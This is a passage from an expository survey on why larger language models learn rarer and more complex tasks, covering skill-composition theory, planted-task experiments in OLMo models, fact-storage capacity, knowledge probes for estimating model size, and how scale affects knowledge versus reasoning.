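The grammar and parity experiments suggest that each additional level of depth has to be learned. But Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that models can gain the ability to combine skills with hardly any additional training. They assume that every piece of text draws on a random set of basic skills, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood it. A model's competence at a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly on texts that require that skill. Its competence at a combination of skills is the share it answers correctly on texts that require all of them.

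To connect this picture to scaling, Arora and Goyal assume that the reducible loss follows a scaling law like that of Hoffmann and colleagues, so it roughly halves when both parameters and data increase tenfold, which takes 100 times the compute. They also assume that the model's errors on the questions fall in step with the reducible loss. Using random graph theory, they conclude that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

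A larger model could combine more skills simply by failing less often at each one. If a model fails at each skill independently 2 percent of the time, it succeeds at a task requiring ten skills about 82 percent of the time. If the failure rate falls to 1 percent, it succeeds about as often at a task requiring 20. In this idealized case, halving the failure rate doubles the number of skills a model can combine with the same reliability.

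The model cannot have practiced all these combinations. With 10,000 basic skills, there are about 417 trillion possible sets of four, while Chinchilla's training text had only 1.4 trillion tokens. If a model is competent at even a tenth of the sets, it must be able to handle many that it never saw. In the quantization model, a language model never learns a skill that is absent from its training text, because the skill's frequency is zero. Under Arora and Goyal's theory, a language model can still acquire such a skill if it can assemble it from common parts.

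In 2023, Arora, Goyal and other researchers turned this argument into a test called Skill-Mix. In the test, a model must write a short text on a given topic that demonstrates several randomly chosen skills, such as using a metaphor. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills. The researchers concluded that it was probably combining skills in ways that were not in its training data, because there are too many combinations of five skills and a topic for most to have appeared there.

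This is good evidence against the idea that models only repeat their training data, but it is less informative about depth. A writer can put a metaphor in one sentence and a logical argument in the next without either depending on the other, whereas each step in a long proof needs the result of an earlier one. The theory also assumes the scaling law and does not examine how a network learns, so it cannot show whether some combinations are much harder to learn than others. In the parity experiment, 13 of the 40 networks failed to learn the composite task even though its parts were in the training data.

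*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) includes prerequisites in a similar theory. It arranges skills in levels, and learning a skill above the first level requires skills from the level below. Within a level, a model can combine two skills if a chain of links connects them. If the links are random, a large connected group forms quite suddenly once skills average more than one link each, so a model's ability at that level can jump. A task that draws on several levels improves more gradually, because its score averages over jumps that happen at different times.

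### Common mechanisms that are hard to learn

In 2026, Michaud conjectured that scaling adds both very rare mechanisms and common ones that are hard to learn. The original quantization model explains only the rare mechanisms, because it assumes that all quanta are equally hard to learn.

The composite parity task shows that networks can fail to learn a mechanism even when many training examples require it. When composite parity was the only task, every example required it, and no network learned it. Similarly, a language model might have many opportunities to use a general method for keeping track of a long argument, but learn it only after learning the necessary parts or seeing far more text. Such a method could lower the loss on many tokens, whereas a rare fact helps with only a few.

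Michaud also guesses that reinforcement learning favors the common but hard-to-learn mechanisms. This is plausible because a model can use one general method to earn rewards on thousands of problems, but practice at solving problems won't teach it obscure facts, such as when a village church acquired its bell. If the guess is right, reinforcement learning should improve multistep reasoning much more than recall of obscure facts, while additional pretraining should improve both.

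## Rare tasks planted in the training data of OLMo models

The networks in the grammar and parity experiments were trained only on puzzles. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) planted invented tasks in billions of tokens of ordinary text and trained language models of five sizes on it, so they knew exactly how often each task had appeared in each model's training. The larger models learned tasks that were too rare for the smaller ones to learn. The paper also proposes a theory in which rarity and complexity delay learning through the same quantity, and a mechanism by which small models lose what they have just learned.

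### What more text cannot give a small model

In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, unlimited training text removes the data term, B/D^b, but leaves the size term, A/N^a. With the constants fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unlimited text would still have a loss of 2.17 nats. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens would have a loss of 2.30 nats, which the 1-billion-parameter model could match with about 350 billion tokens. But a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens would reach 2.13 nats, which the 1-billion-parameter model could not match with any amount of text. By this formula, a model trained on enough text can match one up to about seven times its size, provided that the larger one is trained at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

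Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models must be learning some part of the data that smaller ones never learn. They quote exponents of 0.46 and 0.51 for the argument, but the exponents in the fitted loss formula are about 0.35 and 0.37. The difference does not affect the conclusion, which requires only that the size term stay above zero.

More seriously, the formula may not hold for small models trained on enormous amounts of text. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) compared it with 404 training runs and found the largest errors where model size and data were most out of balance. They got a better fit by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a fitted power before adding the irreducible loss. In their version, too, the size term remains when data is unlimited, so a small model still has its own minimum loss. Neither formula identifies what larger models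 learn that takes them below that minimum.

### The utility rule

To find out what larger networks learn, Huang and colleagues built a simplified problem that they could solve exactly. A network receives examples from a mixture of tasks. In each task, it predicts numbers that depend on several features of the input, and some features affect the answer more than others. No two tasks share a feature. Every input passes through a layer of limited width, and a layer of width N can hold N features.

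They proved that the network with the lowest average loss keeps the N features with the highest utility, where

utility = frequency of the task × weight of the feature within the task

When a network lacks a feature, its loss rises by that feature's weight each time the task comes up, so the missing feature adds its weight times the task's frequency to the average loss.

Suppose that a common task makes up 10 percent of the data and a rare one 1 percent, and that each has four features with weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The network gives its places to the features in this order:

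| Place | Feature | Frequency × weight | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first feature | 0.10 × 1 | 0.100 |
| 2 | Common task, second feature | 0.10 × 1/4 | 0.025 |
| 3 | Common task, third feature | 0.10 × 1/9 | 0.011 |
| 4 | Rare task, first feature | 0.01 × 1 | 0.010 |
| 5 | Common task, fourth feature | 0.10 × 1/16 | 0.006 |
| 6 | Rare task, second feature | 0.01 × 1/4 | 0.0025 |
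| 7 | Rare task, third feature | 0.01 × 1/9 | 0.0011 |
| 8 | Rare task, fourth feature | 0.01 × 1/16 | 0.0006 |

A network with room for three features learns nothing about the rare task. A single feature would remove 70 percent of its loss on that task, but the third feature it learns is a refinement that removes only 8 percent of the loss on the common task. A network with room for a fourth feature uses it for the rare task.

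A task is complex in this theory if its weight is spread over many features. If another task makes up 10 percent of the data but depends on ten features, each with a weight of 0.1, then every feature has a utility of 0.010, the same as the first feature of the rare task. Rarity and complexity both delay learning by lowering a feature's utility, so a feature learned late could belong to a rare task or a complex one, as with the artificial grammars.

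The quantization model contains the same product, but Michaud and colleagues mostly held the second factor constant, whereas the utility rule lets both vary.

However, the features of a complex task in this sense are independent, and the network can learn any one of them without the others, so the task is not necessarily deep. The theory describes tasks with many separate parts better than it describes long chains of reasoning.

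Huang and colleagues tested the rule by training networks of different widths on 32 tasks, whose frequencies followed a power law and whose feature weights fell as in the example above. The networks' losses closely matched the predictions. Training for a million steps instead of 100,000 did not help the narrow networks, which still did about as badly on tasks beyond their capacity as if they had always guessed the average answer.

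In further runs, the researchers also varied the tasks' complexity, so that capturing 90 percent of a task took between 2 and 12 features. Frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, because a model could learn a feature of a rare task before one of a more common task. Utility still predicted the losses well. The rarest task was also the most complex in all these runs, so they did not test a common, complex task against a rare, simple one.

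### How common tasks erase rare ones

The utility rule determines which features a fully trained network should hold, but it does not explain how a network can learn a task that it sees once in a thousand examples while the other examples change the same parameters for other tasks.

The smallest case has one neuron and two unrelated tasks. Each example of a task turns the neuron slightly toward that task and away from the other. According to the formulas of Huang and colleagues with a learning rate of 0.01, one example of the rare task increases the neuron's slight alignment with that task by about 2 percent. If 99 examples of the common task follow, they reduce that alignment by 86 percent, so the network has to learn the rare task almost from scratch each time it comes up. With a second neuron, each task can have its own, and progress on the rare task accumulates.

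The same thing happens in wider networks. A task changes the parameters only while the network still makes errors on it. A wide network learns the common tasks almost completely, so their gradients become weak and stop disturbing the features of rarer tasks. A narrow network never finishes learning the common tasks, so their gradients keep changing every parameter. A rare feature survives in a narrow network only if its utility is higher than that of the network's weakest common feature.

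This extends the Domino effect: if a network is too small to finish learning the common skills, the rare one waits forever.

To test the mechanism, the researchers varied when the rare task appeared but gave every network the same number of rare examples over the whole run. They withheld the task for a fixed number of steps, between 64 and 1,280, and then put all the missed examples into a single batch. After the longest gap, nearly 400 of the 512 examples in that batch came from the rare task.

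Narrow networks learned some of the task from each of these batches but lost it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to keep improving. Longer gaps between batches hurt networks of every width, but narrow ones much more. Networks of medium width learned the task only when the gaps were short. Performance on the common tasks hardly changed.

Measurements between batches showed the rare task's features fading from the narrow networks, which is stronger evidence of forgetting than the final scores. The scores alone would not prove forgetting, because concentrating the examples in a few batches also means fewer updates from the rare task, and the training method limits how far one update can move the parameters.

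Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found a similar effect when they trained finished models further on new material. They pretrained a model with only 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, until it had little capacity left. It could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less. But mixing some of the old material, or text generated by the model itself, into the new training reduced forgetting far more than using a larger model did.

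### Invented tasks in ordinary text

For the test on language models, Huang and colleagues used OLMo, a family of models whose developers have published the training data and code. They trained versions with roughly 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, an open collection of web pages and other text. They gave every model the text in the same order.

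The planted tasks had to be ones that a model could not learn from the rest of the text. The researchers picked 100 tokens at random and secretly assigned each a number from 0 to 99. Every example consisted of two of these tokens followed by an answer:

- In the comparison task, the answer was one of two further tokens, depending on whether the first number was smaller than the second. An example might read "address analyze pony", where "pony" means yes.
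- In the modular addition task, the answer was the token for the sum of the two numbers, with 100 subtracted if the sum was 100 or more.

Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The models trained on half of them, and the researchers kept the other half for testing. A model that had only memorized its training pairs would do no better than chance on the others (50 percent for comparison and 1 percent for addition). To do better, a model must learn the hidden order of the tokens for comparison, or the arithmetic that connects them for addition.

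Task frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10^−3 to 2.4 × 10^−8. In the comparison runs, a frequency of 2.4 × 10^−7 meant one example in each batch of about 4.2 million tokens. At that frequency, each training pair would appear about ten times over a full run of 50,000 batches. At the lowest frequency, each pair would appear about once.

Larger models learned rarer tasks on both the pairs they had trained on and the held-out pairs, so their size did more than give them room to store answers. In the addition task, only the larger models trained at the higher frequencies showed "grokking", in which a model first memorizes its training examples and later learns to solve new ones.

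In Du and colleagues' experiments, models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. The comparison task followed this pattern only at the higher frequencies. At frequencies between 2.4 × 10^−6 and 2.4 × 10^−5, loss on the task fell with loss on ordinary text along roughly the same curve for every model size, so larger models mainly learned faster. At 2.4 × 10^−7, the smaller models deviated from this curve one after another as their loss on the task leveled off, while the larger models kept improving. Even with the same amount of compute, the larger models did better on the task.

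This difference would not show up in the average loss. When each batch contains one example of the comparison task, learning the task perfectly lowers the average loss by at most 0.00000024 bits per token.

The result also complicates Branwen's account, in which general methods replace memorized answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that remembering individual examples of a rare task lets a model discover the general method, because a model that forgets each example before seeing the next never has enough of them to find the pattern. If so, a larger memory could be one reason larger models reason better about unusual problems.

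### Evidence from inside the models

The timing experiment gave a similar result in language models. The researchers planted one comparison example in every batch, or ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones raised the models' loss on the task.

They also found the hidden order of the tokens inside a model that had learned the comparison task, along a single direction in the activity of the first layer. When they replaced one token's position along this direction with another's, the model's answer changed accordingly in 96 percent of cases. Larger models, and models that saw the task more often, represented the order more clearly.

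The evidence for interference is weaker. The researchers selected the neurons most involved in the comparison task and measured whether updates from ordinary text pointed in the same direction as updates from the task. A similarity of zero means that the two do not affect each other. The similarity averaged almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text evidently disturbs the neurons that the small model needs for the task. But a positive average means that these updates pushed the neurons slightly toward the task more often than away from it, whereas the theory predicts that they erase what the model has learned. The fading features in the simplified networks are stronger evidence of interference.

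### Frequency varied, complexity did not

The paper's abstract describes the planted tasks as varying in both frequency and complexity, but the researchers systematically varied only frequency. They explain in a footnote that the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. Modular addition does seem much harder than comparison. When the researchers compared the internal features of models of different sizes, they used runs in which addition was more than 3,000 times as common as comparison. But the two tasks also differed in the number of possible answers and the length of the training passages, so this difference in frequency does not measure the effect of complexity. The language-model runs are good evidence that larger models learn rarer tasks, but the claim that they learn more complex ones rests mainly on the simplified networks.

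Huang and colleagues do not consider their explanation complete. Some networks may be unable to represent a solution, and larger networks may also learn more from each example. They did not test models larger than 4 billion parameters, and their planted tasks covered a limited range of frequencies. They also list heavily overtrained models as untested, although their smallest models came close to being overtrained to that degree. At 210 billion tokens, the 20-million-parameter model had seen about 7,300 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. All five model sizes used the same learning rate schedule, which might have suited the larger models better. Marek and colleagues found that the learning rate strongly affects forgetting, so this might explain some of the difference between sizes.

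An earlier study with different tasks supports the main result. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text. When the biographies made up 20 percent of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters remembered almost nothing from them, even when the researchers trained it 16 times as long and it saw each biography about 3,000 times. It began to learn them when their share rose above 30 percent. Gu and colleagues give an explanation similar to the utility rule. They argue that a model's limited capacity goes to whatever reduces the average loss most, and that learning each of these facts reduced it less than further improvement on web text. They found a similar threshold when the planted task was to calculate the slope of a line through two points, so the effect is not limited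 to facts.

In these experiments, the lowest frequency at which a model could learn a fact fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 1.15. By that estimate, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. The quantization model also predicts a power law.

### Raising the frequency instead of the size

If a task's place in the order depends on frequency times weight, a developer can move it up by adding examples. Huang and colleagues remark that this might teach a model a particular task more efficiently than enlarging the model. In their runs, the smaller models got stuck on the comparison task with one example per batch but not with ten, and ten examples take up only 40 of the 4.2 million tokens in a batch. By comparison, training a model with ten times the parameters on the same text takes ten times the compute.

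Gu and colleagues tried the same approach on real biographies from Wikipedia, with a 410-million-parameter model. They kept the biographies' share of the training text at 10 percent and made individual facts appear more often. Removing half the biographies, so that the rest appeared twice as often, quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. Adding the same facts in a compressed form, which roughly tripled how often each one appeared, increased that number about 20-fold.

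Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained a 163-million-parameter model to say which of two countries is larger. The model learned the task when examples of it made up 0.1 percent of the training text. At 0.01 percent, it instead chose a country by its position in the question. This is weaker evidence of a threshold, because the training text had only 1.1 billion tokens, so the lower share amounted to about 110,000 tokens of examples, which may have been too few.

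A network without spare capacity has to give up something else to learn a rare task. In the worked example, increasing the rare task's frequency from 1 to 1.2 percent would raise the utility of its first feature to 0.012, enough for a network with room for three features to learn it. The network would then lose the third feature of the common task. This is worthwhile if the rare task is valuable and the common one is not, as when a developer trains a small model on text chosen for a particular purpose. But the developer has to know in advance which tasks matter and be able to obtain examples of them, while a larger model also learns rare tasks that nobody thought to select.

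## Recall of obscure facts and the number of parameters

Larger models may differ from smaller ones mainly in how many obscure facts they recall. That would be the strongest case for the view that late gains in prediction are trivia. Researchers can test for this difference without adding anything to the training text, by asking ordinary models questions whose answers appear in few training documents.

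### Accuracy and the number of documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to thousands of quiz questions. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. The count is rough. Of 300 such documents they sampled and read, a third had enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent had something relevant.

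BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000. Size helped with common facts too. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters.

People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30 percent of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the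 first model had mostly failed them as well.

On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose linearly with the logarithm of their size. Kandpal and colleagues extended this line and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people, although their introduction gives 10^15. They did not expect more text to help much either, since different collections of web text largely cover the same facts.

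### What two bits per parameter could hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a language model can store if it has nothing else to learn. They trained models on biographies of invented people with random attributes, then calculated the least information a model must contain to recall those attributes as accurately as it did. After enough training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

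The biographies let us convert a number of bits into a number of people. Each person has one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns. Adding the base-2 logarithms of these numbers gives about 48 bits. The city where someone works adds no bits, because the employer determines it. Remembering which names exist takes another 3 to 9 bits per person, depending on how many people there are. The table applies this calculation to a model with 1 billion parameters.

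| Training text | Times each fact appears | Bits per parameter | People the model could store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only biographies | 1,000 | 2 | 39 million |
| Only biographies | 100 | 1 | 19 million |
| One-eighth biographies, the rest junk | 1,000 | 0.8 | 15 million |
| One-eighth biographies, the rest junk | 100 | 0.05 | 0.9 million |

The result in the first row takes a very large amount of training. If a biography is about 70 tokens long, showing the model 39 million biographies 1,000 times each takes 2.7 trillion tokens, or 2,700 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The last row is closer to real conditions, but each fact still appears 100 times. A detail that appears on two web pages among trillions of tokens is much less likely to be learned.

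So the capacity estimate is an upper limit that ordinary training does not come near for rare facts. A 7-billion-parameter model may have room for all of Wikipedia and still fail many questions about it, because common material keeps taking up that room, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. When Allen-Zhu and Li labeled the good text by putting a special marker in front of every biography, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia, the junk in the last row reduced capacity by a factor of two instead of 20.

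### Open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters

The most extensive recent test is Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which has 1,400 short questions, such as when a bridge opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li chose facts that a model cannot work out from other facts, and sorted them into seven tiers according to which of six reference models was the first to answer correctly. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points. Size alone accounted for 91 percent of the variation in accuracy.

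| Tier | First reference model to answer correctly | Gain in accuracy per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 28 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 30 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 8 points |
| 7 | None | 2 points |

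Within each tier, accuracy follows an S-curve as models grow. It stays low at first, rises steeply over a certain range of sizes and then levels off. This casts doubt on the estimate of 10^18 parameters, because the BLOOM models were probably still on the lower part of the curve for rare facts. Extending a straight line from that part greatly overestimates the model size needed.

Some of this pattern results from how Li defined the tiers, which was by using the answers of larger and smaller models. But the later tiers also contain rarer facts when measured by citations, which don't depend on the models' answers. The median researcher in tier 3 has 6,859 citations, compared with 325 in tier 7.

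Many of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, networks with parts called experts, only a few of which process each token. Their total number of parameters predicted factual accuracy considerably better than the number used for each token. This fits an earlier result by Allen-Zhu and Li, whose networks with 32 experts used less than 9 percent of their parameters for each token but lost only about a quarter of their storage capacity. A developer can therefore add room for facts without a matching increase in the computation needed to run the model.

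Newer models apparently do not recall more obscure facts than older models of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over the same period, developers found ways to get more reasoning out of the same number of parameters. Li calculates that accuracy would have risen by 1.3 points a month if facts had become easier to fit into a small model as quickly as other abilities did.

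Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured size and frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50, and had an automated system check whether the references existed. They fitted the results for 16 models with a single formula:

quality = σ(α × log₁₀ P + β × log₁₀ S + γ)

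P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The other letters are fitted constants. P and S explained 60 percent of the variation across four model families, and between 74 and 94 percent within a family. In the steep part of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised quality by about 0.22 in the Llama family, while ten times as many publications raised it by about 0.08. Ten times as many publications therefore raised quality about as much as 2.3 times as many parameters. This ratio does not apply to single facts, because a larger literature also contains more papers to remember and the models were free to list the most famous ones.

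Smith and colleagues also found that the frequency of scholarly concepts falls with rank as a power law with an exponent of 1.23, which they note is close to the 1.24 that Michaud and colleagues measured for skills in a Pythia model. The match is weak support for the quantization model because the Pythia estimate is very uncertain.

### Rare facts about famous things

A fact can be rare even when its subject is well known. Thousands of pages mention a famous bridge, for example, but few include the year it opened. In Li's data, models named the most prominent institutions and places correctly 73 percent of the time but gave the right founding or opening year only 47 percent of the time. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30 and 26 percent.

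Towns' founding dates were harder for the models to recall than the towns' fame would suggest. Li suggests this is because the date often appears only in the history section of a town's Wikipedia page, while other pages mention the town in connection with its weather or football team. Journals' founding years were unusually easy, probably because every citation of an article repeats the journal's name and a date.

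Citations and similar measures explained only about 35 percent of the variation in how often models recognized a computer scientist. Models recognized the creators of widely used software tools much more often than their citations would suggest, since tutorials and documentation repeat their names. How late a model learns a fact therefore depends on how often people write it down, which may have little to do with how important it is.

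### Guessing the size of closed models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the size of their models, so Li estimated it from the share of questions the models answered correctly. GPT-5.5 answered 83 percent correctly, which corresponds to an open model with about 4.7 trillion parameters. The 90 percent range is 1.5 to 15 trillion.

Even that range may be too narrow. An earlier version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reproduced the work in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This raised the scores of small models, which often guess wrong. They also judged about 9 percent of the questions ambiguous or incorrect. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they did not trust either. Li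 replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The finding that newer models recall no more facts than older ones of the same size held in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC tried, including comparisons within a single vendor or model family.

Li presents the estimates as following from the limit on bits per parameter, but they depend mostly on the statistical regularity that models which know these particular facts also know many others like them. A founding year contains about 9 bits of information, so under the limit alone, the answers to 1,400 such questions would fit into a network with some 6,300 parameters. A developer could break the regularity by training a small model on unusually fact-rich text.

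*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests how accurately models have memorized fragments of well-known texts, instead of obscure facts. The method gives a lower bound on a model's size. For some developers, this bound grows substantially from one generation of closed models to the next, while other developers seem to stay under a fixed limit.

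Michaud informally tests each new model by asking about his own paper with search turned off. He says that they all failed until Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Li has run a similar test about a hacking contest at his university. In May 2024, GPT-4o's answer correctly treated the contest as real but gave made-up names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones from 2023. These anecdotes illustrate newer models recalling facts that earlier ones couldn't, but they don't show whether the cause was the models' size or how often the facts appeared in the training data. People may have kept writing about the paper and the contest, so the newer models' training data could have included more mentions of both.

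### Knowing a fact and guessing at one

A model that gives more right answers may know more, or it may just be more willing to guess. *AA-Omniscience*, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures the two separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions in 42 fields, including law, medicine and software engineering, that only an expert should be able to answer. Models get no search tool and are told to answer only if they are confident. The test reports two figures:

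- Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer, instead of a partly correct one or none.

The table shows five models from late 2025. The last entry comes from DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and the last column is derived from the other two columns.

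| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 31 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 40 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered the most questions correctly by a wide margin, but it almost never declined to answer when it lacked the right answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku got few right but usually declined to answer. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis found that accuracy was strongly correlated with model size, while the hallucination rate was not. So larger models recall more facts, but developers have to train them in some other way to decline questions they would get wrong. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, the firm's current overall index counts accuracy and hallucination rate as separate components.

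Accuracy still depends partly on how cautious a model is, because a model gets no credit for facts it knows but won't state. On Li's questions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51 percent and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73 percent. On tier 5, the newer model declined to answer 85 percent of the time and the older one 15 percent. Caution probably explains most of the difference in scores. The same effect makes Li's parameter estimates implausibly low for some closed models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is less than a fifth of the one for Opus 4.6.

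Results on SimpleQA, an older OpenAI test of short factual questions, are similar to Li's. Among ten open models with published scores, size explained 90 percent of the variation in scores, and models of a given size hardly improved over time. The sample is small, and developers choose which scores to publish.

A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests which facts a model has stored, then which of those it can recall directly, without reasoning first. In leading models, storage rates for the most and least popular fifths of facts differed by only about 5 percentage points, but recall rates differed by far more. In small models, many rare facts were missing altogether. The paper concludes that scale mainly improves storage, and that the largest models would now benefit more from better recall than from greater size.

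This depends on how rare the facts are. On Li's tier 7, which has the rarest facts, the best models got only 22 to 28 percent right, partly by luck. Letting models reason before answering helped most on tiers 3 and 4 and not at all on tier 7, which would make sense if the models had stored many of the moderately rare facts but few of the rarest.

### Does search make stored facts redundant?

Storing a rare fact may waste parameters if the model can quickly look it up. Kandpal and colleagues found good evidence for this in 2022. When they gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose dramatically, and it rose most on rare facts. Adding three paragraphs found by an ordinary keyword search to the prompt also helped most with rare facts, although the search was slightly worse at finding the right page for them.

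*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trains models on anonymized text to keep them from storing facts. Without a source to consult, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 4 percent of the questions in one test of factual knowledge, compared with 35 percent for a model trained normally. But when the models had a passage to read, the confidence of the models trained on anonymized text matched their accuracy more closely, with an average gap of 9.1 percentage points instead of 12.8. Remembered facts may even interfere when a model answers questions from a given document.

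In these experiments, however, the question was already clear and a single passage contained the answer. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model often needs stored knowledge to search well, because it has to recognize an acronym or understand the context before it can write a useful query. They also expect a knowledgeable model to search less often, which saves time and money. They support this with an example chat rather than an experiment.

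The test shows that paid work involves many rare facts, but not that memorizing them is valuable. The six broad areas it covers account for 44 percent of US wages, but employers pay those wages for whole jobs, not for knowledge of particular facts. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, which an engineer who needed it would look up. A commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post doubted that training on the very rarest knowledge was worth the cost, and was surprised that developers had not already given it up.

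Memorizing facts is more useful, compared with looking them up, when nobody knows which fact is missing. A doctor who has never read about a rare disease's telltale sign may see nothing worth looking up. A model with a search tool could enter all the symptoms and perhaps find the disease anyway, but only if it treats the sign as a symptom. In a long argument, a model can fail to look up a fact it needs at every step.

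Search also comes too late to help with learning. If Huang and colleagues are right that models discover general methods by remembering individual examples, large models build skills from some of the apparent trivia they remember, and looking up the same examples afterward would not replace it. This is still a conjecture for fields such as medicine or law. A direct test would compare two models that have the same search tool and reason equally well, but differ in how many facts they have stored. It would use specialist problems where the question does not reveal what to look up.

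## Knowledge and reasoning compared across model sizes

Larger models recall more obscure facts, but their reasoning might improve just as quickly, so the late gains from scale are not necessarily trivial. Several groups have measured knowledge and reasoning in the same models, and most conclude that additional parameters help knowledge more. How reliable this conclusion is depends on how they separated the two, since few questions test only one. A physics problem requires both a formula and a calculation, and a model that has seen a similar problem may recall the answer instead of working it out.

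### More parameters or more text

A developer with a fixed training budget can train a larger network on less text or a smaller one on more. With 6 × 10^18 operations, for example, they could train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, looked for the best model size for factual knowledge and for code separately. They call a skill capacity-hungry if its best model size is larger than the best size for text in general, and data-hungry if it does best in a smaller model trained on more text.

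The researchers trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations. They measured the models' loss on the correct answers in nine knowledge datasets and ten code datasets. They first looked for patterns in nine of the 19 datasets and then checked them on the other ten. For a given budget, knowledge benefited more from additional parameters, especially at small budgets, while code benefited more from additional training data.

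The training text could have caused this difference, because 58 percent of it was rich in facts and only 20 percent was code. To test this, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of factual text from 22 to 85 percent and the share of code from 11 to more than 80 percent, training 16 models on each mixture at the smallest compute budget. The best model size for each skill increased with that skill's share of the text, presumably because a model that sees plenty of examples gains more from extra capacity. But at equal shares, the best model size was still larger for knowledge than for code. The two sizes matched only when the text contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual material.

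The researchers suspect that facts are harder to compress. Thousands of programs sort a list in much the same way, but knowing when one town was founded does not help a model know when another was.

However, equal shares of text do not make individual skills equally common. The code might repeat a few thousand patterns many times, while the factual text mentions millions of facts once or twice each. Knowledge may then need more parameters because each fact is rarer, as with the tasks that Huang and colleagues planted in ordinary text. Consistent with this, Roberts and colleagues found that code tests that included less common programming languages were more capacity-hungry than tests in Python alone, but they had not chosen their datasets to examine this explanation and could not confirm it.

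Code is also an imperfect stand-in for reasoning. Roberts and colleagues chose it to avoid defining reasoning, and they accept that other kinds of reasoning may behave differently. Writing a program also takes factual knowledge, such as the names of library functions. As with proofs, a model can have a low average loss and still fail on the one line that required an idea.

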